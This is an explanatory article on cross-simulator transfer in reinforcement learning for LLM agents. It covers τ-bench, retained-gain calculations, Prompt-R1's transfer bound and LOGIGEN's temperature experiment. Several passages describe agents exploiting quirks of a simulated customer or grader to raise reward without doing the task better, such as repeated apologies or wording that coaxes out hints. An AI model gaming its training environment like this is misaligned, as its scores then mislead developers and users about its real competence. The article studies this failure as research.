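# Do agents trained against one LLM-simulated environment transfer to another, and what does the result show?

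## Language models as training environments and how transfer is measured

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many steps. At each step, it writes a message, calls a software tool or runs a search, then reads the result and chooses its next move. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and each round of training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. This requires an environment that responds to every action the agent takes, over a very large number of attempts. Real customers and live websites are poorly suited to this because they are slow and expensive, and a half-trained agent can do harm when it interacts with them.

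Many researchers therefore use a second LLM to simulate the environment. This simulator writes the customer's replies, or the text that a tool or search engine would have returned, and the agent learns from them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this practice, which it calls "text world models". The survey covers simulators of software and of human users, and dates the field's rapid growth from 2025. In Simia, one of the more extreme methods it describes, a single LLM played the user, the agent and the environment. It generated over 90,000 steps of training data from a handful of example conversations, without using any real system.

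An agent trained with one language model as its simulator may get better at the task, learn habits that work only with that model, or both. To tell these apart, researchers test the agent with a simulator it did not train with, or with people or real tools. Cross-simulator transfer is how well the agent performs with a different simulator without retraining.

Roboticists faced this problem before language-model researchers did. A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking, so engineers train the control program in a physics simulator and then move it to the real robot. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) describes this use, called sim-to-real transfer or "sim2real", as learning in a high-fidelity simulator of the real task and then deploying the result on that task. If the simulator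 gets something wrong, such as friction or motor delay, the control program learns the error, and the resulting loss of performance on the real robot is called the sim-to-real gap. A well-known remedy, domain randomization (Tobin and colleagues, 2017), varies the simulated scenes at random during training so that the real scene looks like one more variant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the roboticists' term to LLMs that play customers. The comparison is limited because engineers can measure friction and correct the simulator, whereas people differ from one another, and one customer may answer the same question in many ways.

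### The training loop

Take an agent that learns customer service. The experimenter draws a task c, say a customer who wants to return a water bottle, and gives it to the simulator as a private briefing. The agent reads the conversation so far, hₜ, and produces an action aₜ, here a message to the customer. The simulator reads the same conversation together with its briefing and produces the next observation, oₜ₊₁. Both texts join the history, and the exchange continues until the simulated customer ends it or the conversation reaches a turn limit. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, a paper about building better simulated users, write the loop as two random draws. In slightly different letters:

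aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

oₜ₊₁ ~ M(· | c, hₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent has observed. M is the simulator, and the tilde means "drawn at random from". The briefing c appears only in the second line because the simulator is given the customer's wishes, while the agent has to find them out.

Once the conversation is over, a scoring rule R turns it into a number, the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

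J(π; M) = E[R(c, h)]

Here h is a complete conversation, and E is the average over tasks and over the conversations that π and M produce together. Because this average depends on the simulator M, a policy that is best for one simulator need not be best for another. The average includes no conversations with real customers.

A common algorithm for this search is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task, the agent holds a group of separate conversations (eight in Phan and colleagues' experiments), and the scoring rule gives each one a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the agent's weights so that the agent is more likely to produce the words it wrote in above-average conversations and less likely to produce those it wrote in below-average ones, with a limit on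 how far one update can go.

Only the agent's own words enter this update. The simulator's replies serve as context, so the agent does not learn to write like the simulator. It learns whatever raised the reward, regardless of why. Suppose a simulated customer drops a complaint whenever the agent apologises twice. If that helps a conversation score above its group's average, training makes the double apology more probable, just as it would for looking up the right order.

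### The simulator's two roles

In reinforcement learning, the transition function is the rule that determines what happens after an action. Li and colleagues define a text world model as a transition function that takes a state and an action and returns a text describing the next state, ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ), where the hat marks a prediction. Their survey reports a study in which models reached about 99% accuracy on single steps in structured text environments such as ALFWorld, a household game. No comparable figure exists for predicting human replies, because there is no single right reply to check against.

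Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, extend the idea to conversation. The user, whether a person or a model, is the transition function because the user's replies determine how the conversation continues. They compare people with role-playing simulators, which are ordinary assistant models instructed to act as a user. These simulators tend to reply predictably, which makes the transition function almost deterministic, whereas people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and show frustration. An agent trained with such a simulator sees a narrow slice of the conversations that people would lead it into. It can fail outside that slice because it has had no practice there, even if it has not exploited anything in the simulator.

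Producing the next observation is one job. An LLM can also produce the reward, by reading the finished conversation and scoring it, and in that role it is a grader. Zhou and colleagues point out that simulated users in agent research often do both. For a transfer experiment the two jobs have to stay apart. Suh and colleagues, for example, base all the simulators in their main comparison on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and leave the reward to two other models, which read the user's hidden goal along with the conversation and give it a score from 0 to 10. The graders, the scoring instructions and the starting assistant stay the same in every condition, so only the simulated user varies. Had one model written the replies and also scored them, a change of simulator would have changed the yardstick too, and nobody could say which change had moved the score. (Agents can also learn to please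 a grader, a related failure with its own experiments.)

### τ-bench, a test with a replaceable customer

Much of the evidence on simulated users comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test built with this kind of separation. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has the company's rules in a document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. The simulated customer, originally played by GPT-4, has an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one instruction, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is in debt and sad, and her replies are very brief.

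Yao and colleagues describe the environment with two transition functions. The database follows a deterministic one, written in Python: the same tool call on the same data always has the same result. The customer follows a random one, a fresh sample from the LLM at every turn. The reward comes from code:

r = r_action × r_output

The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the task's designers specified, and 0 otherwise. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, which in the Davis case are the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. An experimenter can therefore replace the customer with another LLM, or with a person, without changing the tasks, tools or scoring rule.

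τ-bench's scoring has known weaknesses. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could earn a reward of 1 while breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return the customer never confirmed. Zhou and colleagues had people play the customers and then asked them whether the conversations had succeeded. The participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with reward 0 successful, and 33% of those with reward 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. A τ-bench score therefore measures whether the database changes were correct, and is a poor guide to customer satisfaction. Results also vary between attempts at the same task. In the original experiments, a GPT-4o agent solved about 61% of the retail tasks on an average attempt but had only about a 25% chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight, even though the task and the model simulating the customer never changed.

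### A new simulator or a new task

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between tasks, which is a much larger change than switching simulators. They trained agents in one of five environments (a web shop, a question-answering task with search, a crafting game, a household game and a grid world) and tested them in the other four. Training a 3-billion-parameter model in the web shop raised its score there from 15.3 to 87.9 points and its scores in the other environments by an average of 6.3 points.

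Such a result combines the effects of new goals, new commands and new background knowledge. In a cross-simulator experiment on τ-bench, the airline, its rules and its database stay the same, and only the customer's way of talking changes. If the score falls, the agent's knowledge of the airline is not the cause. However, success with a new simulated customer is not evidence that the agent can handle a new kind of job.

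### The transfer table and the retained gain

The results of a cross-simulator experiment fit into a transfer table, with one line for each simulator used in testing (the test simulator) and one column for each agent. Agents differ by their training simulator, the one they learned with. The table also needs a column for the untrained agent, and much depends on that column. Here is an invented example with two simulators, A and B, and scores from 0 to 100:

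| Test simulator | Untrained agent | Agent trained with A | Agent trained with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | not needed here |
| B | 60 | 70 | 85 |

The A-trained agent scores 70 in its matched test, where the training and test simulators are the same, and also 70 with B. These equal scores overstate transfer because B is the easier customer. The untrained agent scores 40 with A and 60 with B, so training with A added 30 points with A but only 10 with B.

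Whether 10 points is a little or a lot depends on how much an agent could have gained with B. The last column supplies that: an agent trained with B directly reaches 85, a gain of 25. Dividing the one gain by the other gives the retained gain. With S(X, B) for the score of the X-trained agent when tested with B, and S(0, B) for the untrained agent's score, it is

retained gain = [S(A, B) − S(0, B)] / [S(B, B) − S(0, B)]

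and in the example (70 − 60) / (85 − 60) = 10/25 = 0.4. The A-trained agent has 40% of the improvement that training with B would have brought. A value of 1 means that training with A was as good for B as training with B itself. A value of 0 means that it brought nothing, and a negative value means that it did damage.

Retained gain can be calculated the same way for any pair of environments, and it can be much lower than the raw score suggests. In Xi and colleagues' results, the shop-trained agent scores 87.9 in the shop and 70.9 in the grid world. But the untrained model already scores 61.8 in the grid world, and a model trained there reaches 86.6, so the shop-trained agent's retained gain is 0.37. Its retained gain in the household game is 0.13. The agent trained in the grid world scores 4.5 in the household game, below the untrained model's 13.2, so its retained gain there is negative,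 at about −0.11.

Computing the ratio requires a second training run to produce a B-trained agent. When the new partners are people, there is usually no such agent because training one in live conversation is impractical, so only the A-trained agent's gain is available. If training with B improves the agent by only a point or two, the denominator is close to zero, and small changes in the measured gains change the ratio a lot. A badly run training with B also shrinks the denominator, which makes transfer from A look better than it is.

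### How scores shift when the agent stays the same

The easy customer B has counterparts in real data. Phan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on τ-bench and changed only who played the customer. They report that the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, 82.4 to 84.4% with three frontier models, and about 48% with two small Qwen3.5 models. Its success rate therefore varied by about 37 points across these LLM customers.

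The human figure in that comparison may come from a different agent than the LLM figures. It is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with an older agent, GPT-5.2, and Phan and colleagues take their other human reference values for τ-bench from the same study. If they took this one too, part of the gap of 19 to 21 points reflects a better agent rather than an easier customer. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by using the GPT-5.2 agent throughout. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks and ran 31 LLMs in the same role. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with LLMs, a smaller gap than in the MIMESIS paper but in the same direction.

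Transcripts from the study suggest that agents score higher with GPT-4o as the customer because it gives more information, which leaves the agent less to do. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and postcode, could not say which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of human turns were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

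A low success rate for the agent does not prove that the simulated customer is realistic. When the customer was played by any of four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or play characters, the agent succeeded less often than it did with human customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex instructions. A simulated customer that loses track of its errand is hard to serve for different reasons than a real person is.

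Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller shift among capable models. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks and ran each simulated customer three times:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 | 1.9 |
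| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 | 3.5 |

The highest and lowest scores differ by almost 9 points, close to the entire 10-point gain that the A-trained agent showed with B in the invented example. The standard deviations matter too, because if every score in that example had an independent error of 3 points, the retained gain of 0.4 would have an error of about 0.15. Small differences in retained gain between two agents therefore mean little without repeated runs.

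Seshadri and colleagues have evidence against correcting for a simulator's difficulty by subtracting a fixed amount. They sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer and gave a sample of 18 to participants in the United States. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this is a statistical effect, since tasks picked for an extreme result over five runs tend to give a less extreme one when repeated. The drop from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain that way. The simulator seems to change which tasks are hard, so measuring transfer requires testing the untrained agent in the new simulator on the same tasks as the trained one.

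In the worst case, the score contains no information about the agent. In a persuasion exercise used by Phan and colleagues, the untrained agent scores 57.5 when GPT-5.6 plays the user and 12.3 when Kimi-K3 does. It scores 0 with Claude Opus 5, because Claude Opus 5 refuses to play the user and the software records each refusal as a failure.

### Three explanations for a gain

If the baselines are sound and an agent gains 30 points with its training simulator, it may have learned a general skill that helps with any customer, such as asking for a missing order number or checking the returns policy before promising a refund. A gain from such a skill should persist with other simulators and with real people.

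The gain may instead depend on a quirk of one simulator, meaning a regularity in its behaviour that the real target (people or working tools) does not share. Using a quirk to raise the reward without doing the task better is called simulator exploitation. For example, an agent might learn to apologise twice because the simulated customer then gives in. If only simulator A behaves this way, the gain disappears when simulator B replaces it.

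A low retained gain does not by itself establish exploitation. In the invented example, the A-trained agent may fall 15 points short of the B-trained one because B is vague where A was precise, so only training with B gives practice in drawing out details. The 30-point gain may also come partly from real skill and partly from exploiting a quirk. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to read the conversations or build simulators that differ in one known respect.

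Even when retained gain is high, the agent may be relying on a quirk that many LLMs share. Zhou and colleagues found that 31 models from several companies departed from human behaviour in broadly similar ways. The models were too polite and too uniform, gave their details early, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. An agent that always receives the name, postcode and order number unasked has little reason to learn to ask for them. Its score would hold up with every simulator that volunteers these details, but would fall with a person who types only two words and a postcode. Adding more simulators of the same kind to the transfer table would not expose the problem. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement among several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt, but that it cannot replace a test with people when the claim is about people.

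## An agent that prompts one large model and is moved to others

In *Prompt-R1*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, the agent, to get better answers out of a large one, which serves as its environment. The large model answers as itself rather than simulating a person, and the reward depends on whether the agent's final answer matches a reference answer, so the agent cannot raise its score by persuading a gullible simulated customer. It can still learn prompts that suit one large model better than others, and changing the large model would reveal this.

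The agent is Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Liu and colleagues trained one version with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they paid for per use, and another with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model they ran on their own server.

### From the question to the reward

One example question is whether the films *The Carter* and *Alibi for Murder* have directors of the same nationality. The agent receives the question with a fixed instruction: explain the question simply, pass it to the large model, and build each later request on what came before. In the first turn, the agent writes a private thought of at most 50 words and a prompt. The large model replies, and the prompt and reply are added to the history. In each later turn, the agent reads the history, thinks again, and either writes a new request or gives its final answer, with a limit of five turns in total.

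In the example, the large model named two directors and described both as American. The agent asked for confirmation, got it, and answered yes, which matches the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini on its own had answered no, as had four other prompting methods. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, since a yes-or-no answer can be right even when the facts behind it are wrong.

The reward has a part for format and a part for the answer:

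R_format = min(1, 0.4m + 0.25p + 0.25n + 0.1c)

Here m is the number of turns before the last in which the agent wrote both a thought and a prompt. The other letters are each 0 or 1: p is 1 if software can extract the final answer, n is 1 if that answer is not empty, and c is 1 if all the required parts are present. The answer part, R_answer, is an F1 score between 0 and 1, which measures how many words the agent's answer and the reference have in common. The two combine as follows:

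R = R_answer, if R_format = 1

R = R_format − 1, otherwise

An agent that answers without consulting the large model scores at most 0.6 for format, so its total reward is at most −0.4, even if its answer is correct. One proper exchange adds the missing 0.4 to the format score. Training therefore forces the agent to consult the large model at least once, and further exchanges increase the reward only if they improve the answer.

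Liu and colleagues trained the agent with a version of GRPO on 5,120 questions from each of eight datasets, with five attempts per question.

### Scores with GPT-4o-mini

The table gives the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. The last column is for the small model working without a large one. The agent did not train on the last three datasets.

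| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini alone | With untrained agent | With trained agent | Agent without GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA (facts from several articles) | 33.6 | 1.6 | 48.4 | 41.4 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 33.6 | 20.3 | 44.5 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.6 | 84.4 | 97.7 | 95.3 |
| DAPO Math (harder mathematics) | 18.8 | 21.1 | 26.6 | 25.0 |
| MusiQue (chains of facts) | 14.1 | 5.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
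| PopQA (popular culture) | 25.8 | 3.9 | 28.1 | 8.6 |
| MathQA (exam mathematics) | 46.1 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading questions) | 13.3 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 63.3 | 49.2 | 70.3 | 39.8 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Over the six training datasets in the table, the trained agent averages 44.0%, GPT-4o-mini alone 34.9%, and the untrained agent with GPT-4o-mini 22.8%, so adding the untrained agent makes the large model's results worse. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the untrained agent gets 2 of 128 questions right, although the same small model gets 36 right when it answers by itself. The agent probably fails by mishandling the procedure, for instance by never giving a usable final answer. Much of the 21-point gain over the untrained agent may therefore come from learning to follow the procedure.

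Liu and colleagues also got about half of the trained agent's 9-point gain over GPT-4o-mini alone with a simpler method. They prompted GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, which raised its average to 39.6%.

Each dataset contributed only 128 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. The gain on PopQA is three questions. Liu and colleagues describe their results as averages of three runs, but every exact-match score corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 128, which would be unlikely if the runs had differed. The consistent direction across the nine datasets is better evidence than any single gain.

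Without the large model (last column), the small model does almost as well in mathematics but falls from 28.1% to 8.6% on PopQA, so most of the correct facts evidently come from GPT-4o-mini. Changing the large model should therefore matter more for factual questions than for arithmetic.

### Scores with other models

To test transfer, Liu and colleagues kept the trained agent fixed and replaced the large model in turn with GPT-5, Grok-4-fast, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Maverick. Their charts compare each model's scores with and without the agent. On the training datasets, the agent helped with questions that combine several facts but did little for mathematics, where the large models were already strong. On the four datasets it had not trained on (the last three in the table and a summarisation task), the average scores improved. Weaker models gained the most.

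These comparisons include neither the untrained agent with each new model nor an agent trained with that model. They show that adding the agent helps, but they can't be used to calculate the retained gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that remains after the agent is moved.

GPT-OSS-20B is the exception, because Liu and colleagues also trained an agent with it and tested both agents with both large models. They conclude that training with GPT-OSS-20B works nearly as well as training with GPT-4o-mini, and that an agent does better with the model it trained with. If so, most of what the agents learned is general, and a smaller part is specific to the model each trained with.

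### The 2Tε bound

Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, their Proposition 3, for why an agent trained with one large model should improve others. Call the training model A and the new model B. The proof makes these assumptions:

- There is a finite set of possible answers, and one of them, Y, is correct.
- In each of T turns the agent chooses a prompt a on the basis of the history. The large model's reply is a random draw from a distribution that depends on a and Y. Write K_A(· | a, Y) for this distribution with model A, and K_B(· | a, Y) with model B.
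- The finished conversation has a score between 0 and 1. J(π; A) is the average score of policy π with model A.
- The trained policy π* is the best available with A: J(π*; A) ≥ J(π; A) for every feasible policy π.
- There is a number ε, at least 0 and below 1, such that for every prompt a and every answer y the total variation distance between K_A(· | a, y) and K_B(· | a, y) is at most ε.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. If it is at most 0.05, for example, the probability of any kind of reply differs by at most 5 percentage points between the two models.

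The first step turns a difference in conversations into a difference in scores. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score of any policy can change by no more than the distance between the two distributions of whole conversations:

|J(π; B) − J(π; A)| ≤ TV(conversations with B, conversations with A)

The second step bounds that distance by the number of turns. Imagine running the two models side by side with the same agent. If their distributions differ by at most ε, one can pair their random draws so that the replies agree with probability at least 1 − ε in each turn. As long as the replies agree, the agent sees the same history and can make the same next move. The chance that all T replies agree is then at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, which gives

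TV ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ ≤ Tε

So moving any fixed policy from A to B changes its average score by at most Tε.

The third step compares the trained agent with a rival policy π. In the worst case the trained agent loses Tε in the move and the rival gains Tε:

J(π*; B) ≥ J(π*; A) − Tε

J(π; B) ≤ J(π; A) + Tε

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

J(π*; B) − J(π; B) ≥ [J(π*; A) − J(π; A)] − 2Tε

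The bracket is the trained agent's lead with the training model. If that lead exceeds 2Tε, the agent stays ahead with B.

With three turns and ε = 0.01, the agent needs a lead of 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06, or 6 points on a 100-point scale, which many trained agents have. With five turns and ε = 0.05, it needs a lead of 50 points, which few agents have. An agent that scores 40 before training would have to score more than 90 after it.

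The algebra is sound. The proof assumes that π* is the best possible agent, which no real training run guarantees, but the third step works for any two policies, so this assumption can be dropped. Two other assumptions do not fit the system Liu and colleagues built. First, their large model reads the whole history, whereas in the proof its reply depends only on the latest prompt and the correct answer. Requiring the limit ε to also hold for every history would fix this, but that is a stricter condition. Second, the training reward runs from −1 to 1, so the bound applies to the answer score and not to the reward itself. On the reward's wider scale, the required lead doubles to 4Tε.

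### How close two real models are

Under Proposition 3, an agent that leads by enough with one model keeps a lead with another if the two models are close enough. Liu and colleagues do not measure how close any two models are (ε), yet they conclude that an agent trained with one model also does better with others.

The paper's own baselines suggest that ε is too large for the bound to guarantee that the trained agent keeps its lead. GPT-4o-mini alone answers 63.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, and GPT-OSS-20B alone answers 50.8%. Passing the question on and copying the reply is a one-turn policy, so under the bound its score can change by at most ε, and ε must be at least about 0.125 for this pair. Over five turns, 2Tε is then at least about 1.25, while the largest possible lead is 1 because scores lie between 0 and 1. The trained agent's actual lead over the untrained one is about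 0.21 on the training datasets, so the guarantee would require ε to be below 0.021. Sampling error of roughly 6 points in the TriviaQA difference is too small to bring ε that low.

The true ε is probably far higher, because total variation compares exact texts. If one model always replies "The capital is Paris" and the other always replies "Paris is the capital", the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even though an agent that uses only the content would do equally well with both. Improvements also count toward the distance. GPT-5 gives correct answers where GPT-4o-mini does not, which increases the distance and weakens the guarantee, even though the agent now has a stronger model to prompt.

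Proposition 3 belongs to an older family of results called simulation lemmas, which bound the error in a policy's estimated value when the estimate comes from an imperfect model of the environment. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual derivations overestimate how errors compound, and proves a bound that grows less than proportionally with the model's error. The expression 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ in the second step above has the same property. With five turns, using it in place of Tε lowers the required lead from 0.5 to 0.45 when ε = 0.05, and from 1.25 to 0.97 when ε = 0.125. An agent with a lead of 0.21 would still fall short in both cases.

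The number of turns is therefore not the main obstacle here. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about learned environment models in general. It argues that error growing in proportion to the number of steps is usually the best one can hope for, and that the likelier source of trouble is the error in a single step, which practitioners do not measure in the way the theory requires. The theory uses total variation distance, which is hard to estimate directly. For two language models, doing so would require comparing the probabilities of every possible reply to every possible prompt.

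### Average differences and the trained agent's path

The bound in Proposition 3 depends on the largest difference between the two models over all prompts. An experimenter who wanted to apply it would probably measure the average difference on a sample of ordinary prompts, but the largest difference can be large even when the average is small.

In an invented case, models A and B behave identically on 99% of the prompts that an untrained agent writes. The other 1% end with "reply in one word", and A answers these correctly while B refuses. The average distance is 0.01, and using that number in the bound would suggest that a five-turn agent loses at most 0.05 when moved from A to B. But training with A rewards prompts that get correct answers, so the agent learns to end every prompt with those words. B then refuses every time, so the distance is 1 on every prompt the trained agent writes,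 and the agent's score falls to what it can achieve without the model's help.

Reinforcement learning favours this kind of drift because it rewards whatever works with A. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the two corresponding forms of the simulation lemma. One uses the model's worst error and holds for any policy. The other uses the average error on data collected by an earlier policy, and adds a second term for how far the new policy differs from the earlier one. In the invented case, the untrained agent supplied the data, and the second term is large because training changed what the agent writes. Measuring the difference between A and B on the trained agent's own prompts would reveal the problem, but this is only possible after training, when testing the agent directly with B is just as easy.

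### What carried over to the six models

Unlike the proof, the transfer experiment gives a result for real pairs of models after training has changed the agent. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 are unlikely to meet the proof's condition, yet the agent improved the average results on new datasets, so it evidently remained useful despite large differences between models. The experiment is also evidence against the worry in the hypothetical case, at least for these six models, because an agent that depended on a reply peculiar to GPT-4o-mini would have struggled with all of them.

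It is less clear which skill carried over. The agent may have learned to split a question into parts and check the replies, which should help with any competent model. It may have learned to carry out the procedure and finish with a short answer in the required form, which would also help with any model, especially one that ignores format instructions. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-flash did extremely badly on DAPO Math, partly because it did not put its answers in the required form. Or the trained small model may answer some questions itself, as it does in mathematics, so the score does not fall much after the move because the large model contributed little to begin with. Testing the untrained agent with each of the six models would show how much training added with each one. Testing the trained agent without the large model's replies would show how much of its score depends on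 them.

Having the large model write the final output would remove some of this ambiguity. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to write advice for each problem. A large model receives the problem and the advice, and its output earns the reward. This paper, too, trains with a cheap model and moves the advisor to stronger ones without further tuning. A gain after the move cannot come from the small model tidying up the answer, because the large model writes it, although an advisor that has solved the problem can still put the solution in its advice.

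## Customer-service agents trained with one simulated customer and tested with another

A simulated customer plays a role, unlike the large model in Prompt-R1, and how it replies affects what the agent learns. Two studies from 2026 trained customer-service agents with one simulated customer and tested them with another. In one, long training made an agent perform worse with a customer it had not trained with. In the other, an early sign of dependence on the training customer disappeared with more training.

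### τ²-bench

Both studies test their agents on *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench. It keeps the retail and airline tasks and adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. For instance, if the customer has no mobile data, the agent may have to talk them through switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone. In the retail tasks, which matter most here, the customer can only talk. As in τ-bench, code compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent passed on any required facts.

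In the original experiments, GPT-4.1 plays the customer at a temperature of 0, and it makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 50 retail conversations. The customer made errors in 40% of the conversations, and in 12% the error made the task impossible even for a perfect agent. The rates were lower in telecom, at 16% and 6%, which Barres and colleagues attribute to the tools, which limit what the customer can do and claim.

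The benchmark and its scores have since changed. *ARGUS* (2026) uses a corrected version called τ³-bench. On the τ²-bench retail tasks, *XYEval* (2026) lists scores from 80.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 89.5% for GPT-5.5. As on τ-bench, scores depend on which model plays the customer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% in retail with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5.

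### A predictable customer and a varied one

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) from Baidu and Tsinghua University generated about 20,000 practice tasks for customer-service agents and trained Qwen models on them. They also ran a smaller experiment to test whether an agent can overfit to its simulated customer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on a subset of the tasks, without the supervised warm-up that preceded their main runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both times, once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0.

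Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. For every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a score z. It then draws token i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the favourite. Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.1 raises both numbers to the tenth power before rescaling them, so the favourite now has a probability of about 98%. A customer at this temperature gives almost the same reply whenever it sees the same conversation. If a question gets a helpful answer once, it will get that answer nearly every time.

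Zeng and colleagues tested both agents on τ²-bench as training went on, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1 as the customer:

| Customer's temperature in training | Training reward | Score with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Score with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Higher, and rises faster | Stays high | Peaks, then falls; in retail the peak comes around steps 600 to 700 and the fall is sharp |
| 1.0 | Lower | Stable | Stable or improving, and ends above the other agent |

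They show these results as curves and do not state the scores at the peak or after the fall. They also give no score for the untrained agent with GPT-4.1, so readers cannot calculate the retained gain.

GPT-4.1 may be a harder or easier customer than DeepSeek-V3.2, but a fixed difference in difficulty cannot explain why the score with GPT-4.1 fell between step 650 and the end of training. A general breakdown in training is also unlikely, because the score with DeepSeek-V3.2, the training customer, held up. The agent evidently lost something that it needed with GPT-4.1 but not with DeepSeek-V3.2.

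Zeng and colleagues also take the higher training reward as a sign that the agent was exploiting the predictable customer, but this is weaker evidence, because an agent that wasn't exploiting the customer could also earn more from it. At a temperature of 1.0, the customer is more likely to misstate its request, and some tasks then fail whatever the agent does. Random replies also make learning harder, because GRPO compares rewards across several conversations about the same task, and some of the differences then come from luck.

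In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated customer. The agent averaged 17.3% on τ²-bench with that customer, 20.3% when the same customer model had stricter instructions, and 21.5% when GPT-4.1 was the customer. They attribute the differences to customer mistakes that cause failures unrelated to the agent's policy.

LOGIGEN's headline result comes from testing an agent with the same customer model used in its training. Zeng and colleagues' main 32-billion-parameter agent scored 79.5% overall on τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, a role the model also played in training, at a temperature of 1.0. They list 80.0% for GPT-5, but GPT-4.1 played the customer in that test, so the half-point difference is weak evidence about which agent is better.

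### What the agent could exploit

An agent rewarded by a language-model grader may learn to write conversations that only look successful. LOGIGEN prevents this by computing the reward from the database. It counts the rows that appear in either the final database or the target but not both, ignoring technical details such as timestamps. A conversation succeeds if the count is zero.

The same distance also gives partial credit. If D₀ is the distance to the target at the start and Dₜ the distance after turn t, the agent's progress is, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

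Pₜ = 1 − min(Dₜ, D₀) / D₀

Suppose the agent has to change the status of two orders. Each outdated row and each missing new row counts once, so D₀ is 4. After one correct change, the distance is 2 and progress is 0.5. A step that reduces progress, or one that the database rejects for breaking a company rule, lowers the credit for that turn even if the conversation later succeeds.

This calculation doesn't take the agent's messages as input. They can affect the reward only through the customer's next action, which may be revealing a detail, choosing an option, agreeing to a change or ending the conversation. So any exploitation in the temperature experiment that involved the agent's wording must have worked by influencing the customer's replies.

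In an invented example, a customer wants to exchange a chair but will accept a refund if the chair is out of stock. When DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer at low temperature, one phrasing of the agent's message makes it recite its whole briefing, including the refund option, so the agent stops asking about alternatives. When GPT-4.1 plays the customer, it answers the same message by mentioning only the exchange. The chair is out of stock, so the agent closes the case without issuing the refund, which leaves the database wrong.

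Zeng and colleagues infer from the reward curves and test scores that the agent exploited response patterns of its training customer. They suggest possible examples, such as wording that draws out extra hints or more favourable replies, but they report no conversations in which the agent does this.

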